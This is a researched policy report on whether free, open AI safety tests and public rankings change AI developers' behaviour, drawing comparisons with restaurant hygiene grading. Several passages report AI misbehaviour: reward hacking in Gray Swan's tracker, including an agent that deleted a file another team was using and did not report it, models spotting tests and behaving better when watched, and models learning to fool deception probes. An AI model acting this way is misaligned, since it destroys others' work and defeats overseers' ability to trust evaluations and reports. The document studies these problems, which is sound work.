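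On 9 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was buying Promptfoo for an undisclosed price. By then more than 350,000 developers had used the company's tool, including teams at over a quarter of the 500 largest American companies, according to its founders, Webster and D'Angelo, in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*. "Developers" here means programmers, most of whom have never trained a model.

OpenAI (2026) planned to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that want AI agents to do office work. Its reason was commercial, since businesses won't give real work to agents unless they can test the agents and keep records for auditors. This commercial incentive is the mechanism in Tsoy's model.

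Programmers adopted the free, open tool, which showed that there was a market for it. Investors then paid for a staff of 23, and OpenAI later bought the company. Nobody had to persuade OpenAI that security testing was worth paying for. But the money went into the kinds of safety that business customers notice, such as preventing leaks of their data. OpenAI might not pay as readily for a tool that tests for dangers to everyone else.

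The purchase also gave OpenAI control of a testing tool that people use on its competitors' models. Both sides promised to keep Promptfoo open source, and Webster and D'Angelo added that it would keep supporting models from many providers. If OpenAI broke that promise, anyone could continue developing the last open version, but they would need staff to maintain it. OpenAI has some reason to keep the free tool going, because it brings in people who may later pay for Frontier. OpenAI's *Red teaming*, a guide for programmers, recommends Promptfoo to those who want an open-source option.

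Anthropic did the opposite with Petri, giving the tool away to make it independent. This may be because the two tools are used differently. Petri's results are useful to Anthropic only if outsiders believe them, while companies mostly use Promptfoo to learn about their own applications and can check the results themselves.

### Adoption is not additionality

Even a test that a developer names in its safety policy may not have changed what the developer did. Without WMDP, xAI might have written its own questions about weapons, since it was willing to work with the non-profit SecureBio to build a private test of biology and chemistry requests. If it would have, WMDP saved it money and may have let it test sooner. If xAI would otherwise have tested only for refusals, WMDP added a whole category of testing. The model cards don't show which is true.

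A developer can also run a test and ignore the result. In August 2025 xAI adopted a rule that it would release a model only if the model lied less than half the time on MASK. About a week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time, as *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* pointed out. xAI explained the release by saying that people would use the model for programming and not as a general assistant. Its December policy kept the threshold.

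By August 2026 xAI had changed how it graded the test, no longer counting an answer as a lie if the model was obviously playing a role. Grok 4.6 lied 1.9% of the time on this version. The change may be an improvement, because playing a role isn't lying, but the new figure isn't comparable with the old one or with other developers' scores on the original test. Because the test was released on open terms, xAI was free to alter it, and anyone with access to the model can still run the original.

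To show that a free test led developers to do testing they wouldn't have done anyway, a researcher would have to look at timing and compare the danger it covers with others. Suppose a free test for one danger appears in March and no free test exists for a similar one. If developers' system cards start to cover the first danger that summer and still leave out the second a year later, the free test probably made the difference. If the cards start to cover both at the same time, the developers were probably going to test for them anyway. Old system cards are public, so a researcher could make this comparison now for dozens of tests, although the cards would leave out any testing that developers keep private.

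Low adoption doesn't prove that a tool had no effect. A developer might read a published test and write a harder version that it never mentions, or somebody else might use the tool on the developer's model. AISI runs many of its own evaluations on Inspect and had tested more than 30 advanced models by the end of 2025. Beaumont reports that AISI's work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological misuse found dozens of weaknesses in their safeguards. The companies could act on those findings without installing any of AISI's software, provided they had agreed to give AISI access.

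## Do public tests and rankings change how AI developers behave?

A shared test lets outsiders compare AI developers, but it puts pressure on a reluctant one like Developer C only if a bad score drives away customers or attracts a regulator's attention. Researchers can't measure this effect cleanly because there are too few AI developers and they change too many things at once. Economists have had more success measuring how public scores affect restaurants.

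### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station used hidden cameras to show viewers unsanitary restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display a hygiene grade in the window. Inspectors had been scoring kitchens out of 100 for years, but restaurants didn't have to show customers the results. From January 1998 every restaurant received a card after its next inspection, with an A for 90 or more, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79.

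*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compared inspection scores and sales at 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Inspectors came at random times, so some restaurants got their cards months before others for reasons unrelated to hygiene. Cities in the county also made displaying the card compulsory on different dates, and until then owners could choose whether to show it.

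Compulsory display of the cards raised hygiene scores by 4.4 points, or 5.3%, after adjusting for changes in the scoring rules. Before the cards, a restaurant's sales didn't depend on its hygiene score. Afterwards, sales rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. The average restaurant sold about $260,000 of food and drink a year, so an A brought in roughly $13,000 more than a B. Only part of that was profit, but it gave restaurants a new financial reason to improve their hygiene.

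Scores also rose by 3.9% where displaying the grade card was optional, perhaps because owners expected it to become compulsory. But sales in those places didn't differ clearly between grades. Jin and Leslie suggest that customers who saw no card assumed the inspector hadn't visited yet, so a restaurant with a B could hide its card without losing sales.

Higher scores don't prove that kitchens got cleaner. After the grade cards were introduced, suspiciously many restaurants scored exactly 90, probably because inspectors overlooked small faults that would have kept a restaurant from getting an A. So Jin and Leslie also checked hospital records, and found that grading had reduced admissions for food-related illness by 20%.

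That famous finding doesn't hold up. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the hospital data from five years to 26. Ho and colleagues found that Southern California had a large salmonella outbreak shortly before grading began. Illness then fell across the region, and the original method shows almost the same "effect" in nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading.

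In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) accepted that the fall in Los Angeles was insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California, but suggested that the grades might also have improved restaurants elsewhere in the region. If so, grade cards in one county would have had to cut illness by about a fifth across the whole region almost immediately. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) raised this question in the title of their response, *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*.

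New York's results look better. After the city began grading restaurants, *Salmonella* infections fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state, according to Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018). But this result also comes from comparing one city with its surroundings, so a local outbreak could distort it in the same way.

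Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the scores or the sales figures, so the Los Angeles study is still good evidence that customers respond to a public grade and that businesses then get better grades. It isn't good evidence that fewer people get hurt.

Even customers' response to restaurant hygiene grades may not carry over to AI. Diners see the grade at the door, and a dirty kitchen could make them ill. People choosing a chatbot usually see no grade, and may not much care whether the model would help a stranger make a weapon.

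### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots, on 100 indicators of openness. One indicator is whether a company discloses the wages it pays for data labour. The index measures what companies reveal, not how safe their models are. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) gives the average score for 2023, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives the later averages.

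| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Original list |
| 2024, six months later | 14 | 58 | Same list |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | Revised, with a higher bar |

A change in method makes it hard to tell whether the index worked in 2024 and then stopped working. In 2023 the researchers looked for public information themselves, while in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports. Some of the 21-point rise may come from companies reporting information they already had but hadn't published. The index prompted that disclosure, but the disclosure doesn't show that any company changed how it built a model.

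The fall in 2025 is also hard to interpret, because a company that disclosed as much as before could lose points under the stricter list. The researchers also added DeepSeek (which scored 32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). The other nine companies must have averaged about 50, so adding these four lowered the average by about nine points.

Comparisons between companies are more informative, since all of them were scored on the same revised list. Mistral fell by 37 points, Meta by 29 and OpenAI by 14. IBM and Writer rose significantly, and IBM's 95 was the highest score in the index's history. Among the six companies included in every edition, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second to fifth and sixth, while AI21 Labs and Anthropic rose from fourth and fifth to first and second.

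Developers that sell only to businesses scored much higher than the rest, especially on disclosing how they make their models. This fits the idea that disclosure depends on who is buying. A bank's lawyers may insist on knowing what data went into a model before the bank signs a contract, while few consumers who use a chatbot will ask. But the lawyers would probably have asked even without an index, so the index may not be why these developers disclose more.

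Companies have also become less willing to take part. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report when the researchers contacted them fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Mistral and Anthropic, which had both prepared reports in 2024, left the researchers to prepare them in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven companies that submitted reports and six that didn't. Anthropic still ranked high among the six long-standing companies, which suggests that declining to help did it little harm.

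Some information may be going privately to governments, where regulators can act on it but customers can't. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which reviewed 13 organisations, found uneven progress and warned that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI developers on their safety practices. In the first round, in 2024, Anthropic got a C and the other five companies got D+ or lower, including Meta, which failed, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in a forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*.

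For the fourth edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies using evidence on 37 indicators.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D− | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | No |
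| xAI | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | No |

Public tests count directly toward these grades, whose indicators include results from two Stanford test suites, a collection called TrustLLM and tests by the Center for AI Safety. The institute told Mistral to improve its weak results on such tests. It could give this advice whether or not Mistral runs the tests itself. This is an example of the comparison channel, though a grade can change a developer's behavior only if somebody cares about it.

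Meta is the most promising example of a developer responding to its grade. It received a failing grade in 2024, and between the last two editions it rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety framework. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI also published or updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the EU, so the law may well have influenced developers more than the grades did. xAI's overall grade still fell to an F.

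Meanwhile, the four highest-ranked companies all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached dangerous thresholds. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was breaking down before governments had built a lasting replacement. A ranking is poorly suited to preventing this, because companies that all weaken their pledges keep their places. The institute's experts grade against absolute standards, so they could have lowered all four companies' grades, but only OpenAI's overall grade fell.

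The index has had more success in getting companies to answer. Cumming (2025) announced in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five leading companies had taken part in its survey for the first time. Five companies also answered in 2026, and they took the top five places. They ranked high partly because they answered, since answering is one of the 37 indicators and gives the experts more to credit, so companies have a reason to reply.

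Press coverage may not add much pressure on any particular company, because a reader who learns that every company is failing has no reason to switch from one to another. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI companies’ safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025), for example, named Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Meta together as falling short.

### Two rankings from 2026

Both indexes mostly grade what companies disclose and promise. In July 2026, the AI security non-profit FAR.AI instead ranked models by how they respond to attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to make a model reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Under identical conditions, the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300.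 FAR.AI called the gap "hundredfold" in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026).

A price in dollars is easy for a journalist or a customer to understand. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard using only defences that other developers already use, so a company with weak safeguards can't easily call it impractical. But attackers can also use the ranking to choose which models to try, just as they can use a software flaw published before there is a patch.

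On 1 December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a broader ranking, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 17 tests and has reports on 78 models. One test measures reward hacking, which means cheating on a task, for instance by tampering with the program that scores it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

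*New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven best models in the tracker all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and models whose weights anyone can download did worst.

There seems to be no public record of xAI or Google changing its safeguards because of FAR.AI's results, and Gray Swan's tracker is too new to have had much effect. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in only 8.0% of runs, but Gray Swan dates it to 18 November, before the tracker's launch, so bad publicity from the tracker can't explain the low rate. Some safety scores also improve because models become more capable. But Gray Swan plans to run every new release through the same tests, so in a year or two it should be possible to see whether the lowest-ranked companies catch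 up, and whether they improve faster on the tests it publicises than on other measures.

### How an open test wears out

A language model can pass a published test by memorising the answers. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, which may include the test. This is called contamination, and it makes the score misleading.

Training on a test's contents can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is, depending on the test. WMDP measures knowledge useful for making weapons, so a model trained on its questions and answers scores higher and looks more dangerous. A model trained on a list of harmful requests and correct refusals looks safer. A developer that wants good safety results therefore has a reason to keep tests like WMDP out of its training data, but much less reason to keep out tests of refusal.

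One defence against models training on test questions is to put the same long random string of characters in every file of the test. Developers can then discard any document that contains the string before training. Testers can also ask a finished model to complete the string, and if it can, it has probably seen a file that contained it. But this defence relies on developers to do the filtering, and it fails if someone copies the questions into a blog post without the string.

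A developer can also train towards a test without using its questions. For example, a company could write thousands of requests similar to those in HarmBench and train its model to refuse them. This might teach the model to refuse harmful requests in general, which is what HarmBench's makers wanted. But the model might learn to refuse only requests that look like HarmBench's, in which case its score would improve but its users would be no safer.

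Leslie warned that American health insurers might change their behaviour to get the best grade on report cards, even if the criteria were poor (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2005). Ho and colleagues cite a study by Dranove and others which found that public report cards on heart surgery did more harm than good because hospitals became choosier about their patients. Similarly, a model can improve its score on a refusal test by refusing harmless requests along with harmful ones.

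### When a model notices the test

Many capable models can detect when they are being tested, and may behave better as a result. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports that outputs identifying the situation as a test were notably more common from Google's Gemini 3 Pro than from Gemini 2.5 Pro, though still much less common than from recent Claude models. A good score from a model that detects tests is weaker evidence that it will behave well in real use, although detecting a test doesn't necessarily change a model's behavior.

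Anthropic also describes two ways to make its automated audits more realistic. A language model checks each message the auditor writes and sends back any that look implausible to be rewritten. Researchers rewrote the scenarios with more concrete detail, so the auditor had less to make up. With both changes, the rate at which Claude models wrote that they were being tested fell by a median of 47.3%.

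That leaves about half of the problem, and the figure counts only suspicion that appears in a model's output. Some clues also can't be removed, because a scenario that tests what a model does with unusual authority and secret files has to include them, and they are themselves suspicious. For realism, the researchers made temptations less obvious by putting them later in the conversation and surrounding them with routine material, but some models then missed them altogether. The results therefore don't distinguish a model that missed the secret files from one that saw them and left them alone.

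A model can recognize that a test scenario is artificial without having seen it before, so keeping tests secret doesn't solve this problem. Publishing them probably makes it worse, because later models learn what a test looks like from the published scenarios and articles about them.

### Open methods and hidden questions

A funder who keeps a test secret loses some advantages of openness. Outsiders could repair the faulty tests in Inspect Evals because they had access to them, but they can't find faults in a secret test. An open test also lowers the cost of testing (*c*) for every developer, while a secret one can't help Developer B at all. However, a secret test's scores stay informative for longer, so it can keep putting pressure on companies.

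In August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating the abilities of the most advanced models but decided not to publish it (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #79*). There may be good reasons for this, particularly if the details would help someone build a weapon. But outsiders can't judge whether the framework tests the right things, and other governments can't copy it.

Testers can publish their method and hide only the questions. Los Angeles did something similar with restaurant inspections. Owners could know that they would lose five points for a food temperature violation and three for evidence of cockroaches, but not when the inspector would come, so the easiest way to be ready was to keep the kitchen clean. Gray Swan publishes its methods and every result but keeps the questions private so that they stay out of training data. It also collects new attacks from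 public competitions, which supply material that developers haven't trained against.

A test maker could also publish half of the questions and keep an equally difficult half private. Developers would use the public half to find and fix faults, and evaluators would use the private half for rankings. If a model handled 95% of the public questions safely but only 70% of the private ones, the developer had probably trained the model to do well on the public half, and the gap itself would be worth publishing.

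To test a closed model, an evaluator has to send the hidden questions to the developer's computers. Unless the developer agrees not to keep them, it could train on them later, so someone has to keep writing new ones. A charity that pays for a free test should probably set aside money for replacement questions from the start, because the test loses value every year.

Petri's auditor generates a new conversation for every run, so memorising old ones wouldn't help a model much. A developer could still train towards the published scenarios, though.

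### Evaluators and the companies they test

Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, but *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about both the science and the evaluators' independence. An evaluator that wants to test the next model before its release needs the developer's permission, and may also want the developer's money. Either gives it a reason not to be too harsh. The inspectors in Los Angeles seem to have raised many scores from 89 to 90 even though they worked for the county.

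People also move between evaluators and developers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) discloses that Klyman took a job at Google, one of the companies in the index, in October 2025. The team had finalised the scores by then, he took no further part, and a colleague reviewed his contributions. That is a sensible way to handle such a move, and a ban would be hard to defend when so few people know how to evaluate AI models.

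An evaluator can be independent of developers and still not be neutral. The Future of Life Institute gives companies credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence and for their positions on AI regulation. A company that disagrees with the institute about policy can blame a bad grade on that disagreement, which is harder to do with a test that anyone can rerun.

An evaluator's independence matters more when its test questions are hidden, because the public has to trust whoever holds them. Los Angeles County's health department sent inspectors back to restaurants at random to check for bribery and altered scores. An AI evaluator could similarly give a sample of its hidden questions to a second organisation that takes no money from the developer, and publish both sets of results.

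## Do open safety tools also speed up AI capabilities?

Some safety research makes AI models more useful as well as safer. A method that gets a model to follow instructions, for example, also gives its developer a better product to sell. This is a capability spillover, a gain in a model's general abilities from work meant to improve safety. Unlike risk compensation, it doesn't depend on a company deciding to take more risk.

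Open release gives the method to every competitor at once, including those with no interest in safety. Developer C, which wouldn't run even a free test, would still adopt a free method that made its model better. A funder could then be paying to speed up AI development, and the least careful companies would gain as much as anyone. Even if each model became a little safer, everyone would have less time to prepare for the next one.

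### Learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known case. A language model first learns to predict text, so it may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it. In RLHF, people compare the model's answers and pick the better ones. A second model learns to predict their choices and gives each answer a score (the reward). The developer then trains the language model to produce high-reward answers, with a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

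Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, give the ideal result of this training:

π\*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Here π₀ is the original model's probability of giving answer *y* to prompt *x*, π\* is the probability after training, *r* is the reward, and *β* is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model gives a helpful answer 10% of the time and an unhelpful one 90% of the time, and the helpful answer's reward is 3 points higher. With *β* = 1, training multiplies the odds of the helpful answer by about 20, so its probability rises to 69%. With *β* = 0.5, it rises to 98%.

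Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can train a model to refuse to help with crimes more often or to write clear computer code more often, depending on which responses people prefer. OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its launch in November 2022.

Paul Christiano, who led the first paper on RLHF in 2017, defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that RLHF wasn't very important to companies' profits, that imitating good examples worked nearly as well, and that others would increasingly have developed it anyway. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF* quotes Christiano describing RLHF as a "basic solution" that would make it easier to work on harder safety problems.

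A critic replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3. On this view, RLHF set off a race between Google and Microsoft and drew roughly $10 billion of extra investment into AI. Christiano attributed ChatGPT's impact more to its free and convenient interface, and to the public not having noticed how good language models had become.

Comparing two earlier OpenAI models gives a rough idea of how much RLHF adds. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the answers that reviewers had rated highest, and text-davinci-003 with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons suggesting that the difference was modest. But OpenAI may also have changed the training data between the two models. And because text-davinci-002 had already learned from human ratings, the comparison misses part of what human feedback contributed. The critic pointed instead to Microsoft's Bing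 chatbot, which behaved aggressively towards users in early 2023. Another commenter guessed that it had been trained without RLHF. If that guess was right, companies may have needed RLHF to make a product they could sell.

Christiano and the critic ended up closer to agreement than they began. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would be 2% to 5% of it, which Christiano thought plausible. Christiano estimated that an increase of this size would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. The critic thought this money would speed up AGI three to five times as much as other AI investment, and saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse.

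All these numbers are guesses. But the critic also said that, apart from Anthropic, no other lab focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF training before ChatGPT, although the method had been public since 2017. If so, Christiano was too confident that others would soon have done the same, and publishing the method did little to spread it until a successful product showed its value.

### Induction heads and H3

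Interpretability could speed up AI less directly, because an engineer who understands why a model works may be able to design a better one. In 2023, the safety researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan discussed whether to publish interpretability research. A finding might improve models directly, inspire someone else to improve them, or help developers check more quickly whether a change in training had worked. They knew of very few such gains, but warned that this might only be because interpretability was still weak. Tools good enough to detect deception could probably also be used to improve models.

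Their concern was partly about induction heads, which Anthropic researchers had studied in transformers. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts the word that came after it. If a text has already mentioned Ada Lovelace, for example, an induction head helps the model predict "Lovelace" the next time "Ada" appears.

In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used this research to improve state space models, a rival to the transformer. Transformers rely on attention, which compares each word with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. State space models instead carry forward a running summary, and their computation grows only slightly faster than the length of the text. But they were worse at language, and Fu and colleagues suspected this was because they couldn't recall and compare earlier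 words well enough.

The researchers tested this with a task based on induction heads, in which a small model had to recall the symbol that followed a special marker. They then designed a component, H3, to do what the older state space models couldn't. One part of H3 detects a marker, another stores what came after it, and multiplying their outputs with the current input lets the model compare words. The table also shows how well larger models predicted web text, measured by perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step.

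| Design | Correct on the recall task | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer (attention) | 100% | 20.6 |
| S4D, an older state space model | 35.6% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces, another older one | 6.8% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 21.0 |
| Gated State Spaces plus two attention layers | – | 19.8 |
| H3 plus two attention layers | – | 19.6 |

H3 alone performed nearly as well as the transformer, so the interpretability research seems to have helped. But only the hybrids beat the transformer, and the hybrid with an older state space model did almost as well as the one with H3. Most of the hybrids' advantage over the transformer came from combining the two kinds of model, not from the component that induction heads had inspired.

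One participant in *Interpretability externalities case study*, a discussion of H3, knew of no such gain that had lasted as models grew. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, counts H3 and a later design called BASED as real improvements. One of H3's designers also helped create Mamba, a better-known state space model that builds on H3. Nvidia has used Mamba in its Nemotron language models. The idea therefore survived, although it's hard to say how much of Mamba's success goes back to induction heads.

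Another participant in the discussion argued that interpretability research helps capabilities more than safety, because improving capabilities is easier and more people work on it. But if developers already have many ways to improve a model, one more may add little, while a single workable method could matter a great deal for a safety problem that has none. However, Potts's assessment gives some support to the pessimists, because it lists several model improvements that came from interpretability but no comparable success for safety.

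### Training on what the tools find

More recent work uses interpretability during training. In *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the company Goodfire tried to reduce hallucinations, or made-up facts, in Google's open Gemma 3 model. A stronger model with web search checked Gemma's claims and its attempts to correct them. The researchers then trained probes, small networks that read Gemma's internal numbers, to predict the stronger model's verdicts. They used these predictions to reward Gemma for withdrawing or correcting false claims, at about one ninetieth of the cost of using the stronger model.

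The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but only 10 percentage points of that came from the trained model making fewer false claims initially. The rest came from using the probes to flag doubtful claims and having the model correct them. Gemma's scores on standard tests stayed about the same, so it became more reliable without becoming more capable in general. This is close to what a safety funder would want, although a more reliable model is also easier to sell.

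Bhalla and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, the kind of interpretability tool in Gemma Scope, to examine Dolci, a public dataset of preferred and rejected answers. They found concepts that were more common in one group than the other, and discovered that training on Dolci made a model easier to jailbreak. A developer can discourage an unwanted concept by changing the reward to *r* − *λs*, where *s* measures how strongly an answer expresses the concept and *λ* sets the size of the correction. Reversing the sign encourages the concept instead. The researchers used their methods to strengthen a model's safeguards, but also to make a model more playful, a change a company might make just to attract users.

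Training on these signals could also make them useless for oversight. If a developer penalises a model whenever a probe detects deception, the model may learn to deceive in ways the probe can't detect. In *Goodfire and training on interpretability*, critics call such training "The Most Forbidden Technique". Prasad and colleagues ran their reward probes on the original model's internal numbers, which training couldn't alter, but the trained model could still learn to write text that fooled the probes. Goodfire accepts that a model can eventually find new ways to express a concept its developer tries to suppress. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, Goodfire's Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath consider their methods immature and probably wouldn't use them on the most advanced models yet.

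### When a safety test measures capability

A published test gives developers a target. Even if a model's training data doesn't include the test, a company may be able to raise its safety score just by building a more capable model. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines how many safety tests have this problem.

The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general capability, in subjects such as mathematics and medicine, and put the tests on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varied most between models. They used this combination, which captured about 71% of the variation, as each model's capability score. They then compared the models' ranking on capability with their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means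 one is the reverse of the other.

| Test (higher scores are safer) | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answering expert science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally | 33.2% |
| HarmBench with GCG attacks | Resisting automated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
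| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just agreeing with the user | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking dangerous knowledge | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. Around half of the safety tests were closely correlated with capability, including TruthfulQA, the most popular safety test in Röttger and colleagues' survey of model releases. A developer could improve its TruthfulQA score by making its models more capable, which it already planned to do, so a free copy of the test gives it little reason to do extra safety work. More capable models were no better at resisting jailbreaks and were more sycophantic, so tests of those problems are more likely to lead to extra work.

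GPQA's makers wanted to help researchers study how people can supervise an AI that knows more than they do. By 2026, Wang, Han and colleagues were using it in *Safety, or Just Capability?* as half of their measure of models' general knowledge. Developers can also use automatically scored tests to reward a model during training. For instance, a company could use free hacking challenges to train a better hacker, even if the challenges' makers only wanted to detect the danger.

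Newer studies partly confirm the pattern. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, gave 56 tests to 53 models and kept 48 for their main analysis. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability tests than to other tests with the same label. More capable models tended to do worse on the privacy and unsafe behaviour tests. The results were similar for models released before and after October 2024.

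In an example from BBQ, one of the bias tests, a model is told that Maria and John went to the gym together and has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, but a model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ was more closely related to scores on reasoning tests than to scores on other bias tests. Refusal tests were an exception to the general pattern, but models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often.

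A model's capability seems less closely tied to how it tends to behave than to what it knows. Wang and colleagues found that models with more general knowledge completed more ordinary tasks, with a correlation of 0.60 across 20 models. The correlation between general knowledge and avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44 across 21 models, but it shrank to −0.16 when they expanded the group to 40. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular ranking of general ability. Small groups of models can give misleading results, so test makers need to repeat these comparisons as new models appear.

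### Publish, delay or restrict?

Funders could favour work that improves safety without improving general ability. Ren and colleagues found that people are bad at guessing which tests meet this standard, so they recommend that makers of new tests report how closely scores correlate with general ability.

Sometimes a different scoring method is enough to make a safety score depend much less on accuracy. Suppose one model is 90% sure of every answer and is right 90% of the time, while another is 60% sure and right 60% of the time. Both models' confidence matches their accuracy exactly, so both have a calibration error of zero, because that measures only the gap between the two. The Brier score, another common measure, also rewards accuracy. On questions with two possible answers, it gives the first model 0.09 and the second 0.24, where lower is better. Across language models, Ren and colleagues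 found a 95.5% correlation with accuracy for the Brier score and 20.1% for calibration error.

One participant in the H3 discussion recommended that interpretability researchers study models' values instead of how models work in general. But researchers who look only for known problems may miss others.

Hobbhahn and Chan preferred to decide case by case how widely to share findings. They recommended publishing low-risk work widely, but showing findings that could greatly advance capabilities to a few trusted people first, because nobody can take back a finding once it is online. A delay helps only if somebody uses the time, for example to build a defence or check how much the finding improves models.

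A stricter option is to give access only to vetted users, such as the labs' safety teams and selected outside researchers. This makes more sense for a test that could help criminals, such as one on weapons, than for a method that could speed up AI development. A developer has good reason to keep the test away from criminals, but its safety staff work for the same company as the people who would most like to use the method. Outsiders would find it very hard to tell whether the safety staff had shared it.

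Secrecy also hinders safety work. The largest developers can build their own tools, but a university or a small company may have no substitute for a tool it can't get. Restrictions could keep new researchers out of the field. Similarly, Celera's restrictions on gene data held back many scientists who weren't its competitors.

Defenders of publication add that developers would soon have found most of these methods themselves, and that safety researchers contribute little to capabilities compared with the companies' much larger teams. But if developers would soon have found the methods anyway, publishing them also does less for safety. Most papers probably do contribute little to capabilities, but a few findings may account for most of the effect on capabilities, as Hobbhahn and Chan warned. A funder could therefore publish routine tests and tools by default and reserve careful review for the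 rare method that might change how developers train or design models.

### Measuring the net effect

To measure a method's effect on a model, researchers could train copies of the model with and without the method, using the same data and the same amount of computing. They would then compare the copies' safety, general ability and appeal to paying customers. For RLHF, this would avoid the main problem with comparing OpenAI's two older models, which may have differed in other ways too.

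To estimate the effect of publication, researchers would also need to know who used the method and when they would otherwise have found it. They could compare methods published immediately with similar ones held back, and see how soon each appeared in competitors' models. Citations would help, but a paper can credit safety research for an idea that accounts for only a small part of its results, as H3 does.

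Researchers could express both effects as time saved. If publication brought safety forward by a year and capabilities by a week, it would almost certainly be worthwhile, but if it brought both forward by six months, the case for publishing would be much weaker. The best evidence is probably in developers' internal records of which outside methods they tried and how much each helped. Developers have commercial reasons to keep those records private, so an independent auditor might have to examine them and publish only the totals.

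## When do law and licence terms turn a free tool into an obligation?

Inspect's licence doesn't require anyone to use Inspect, and most other free safety tools come with equally few conditions. A developer's obligation to use one usually comes from a court, a regulator, a customer or an insurer, or from a funder who attached conditions to a gift. Courts can create an obligation that nobody planned, because in negligence cases they consider the price of a precaution when deciding whether a company should have taken it.

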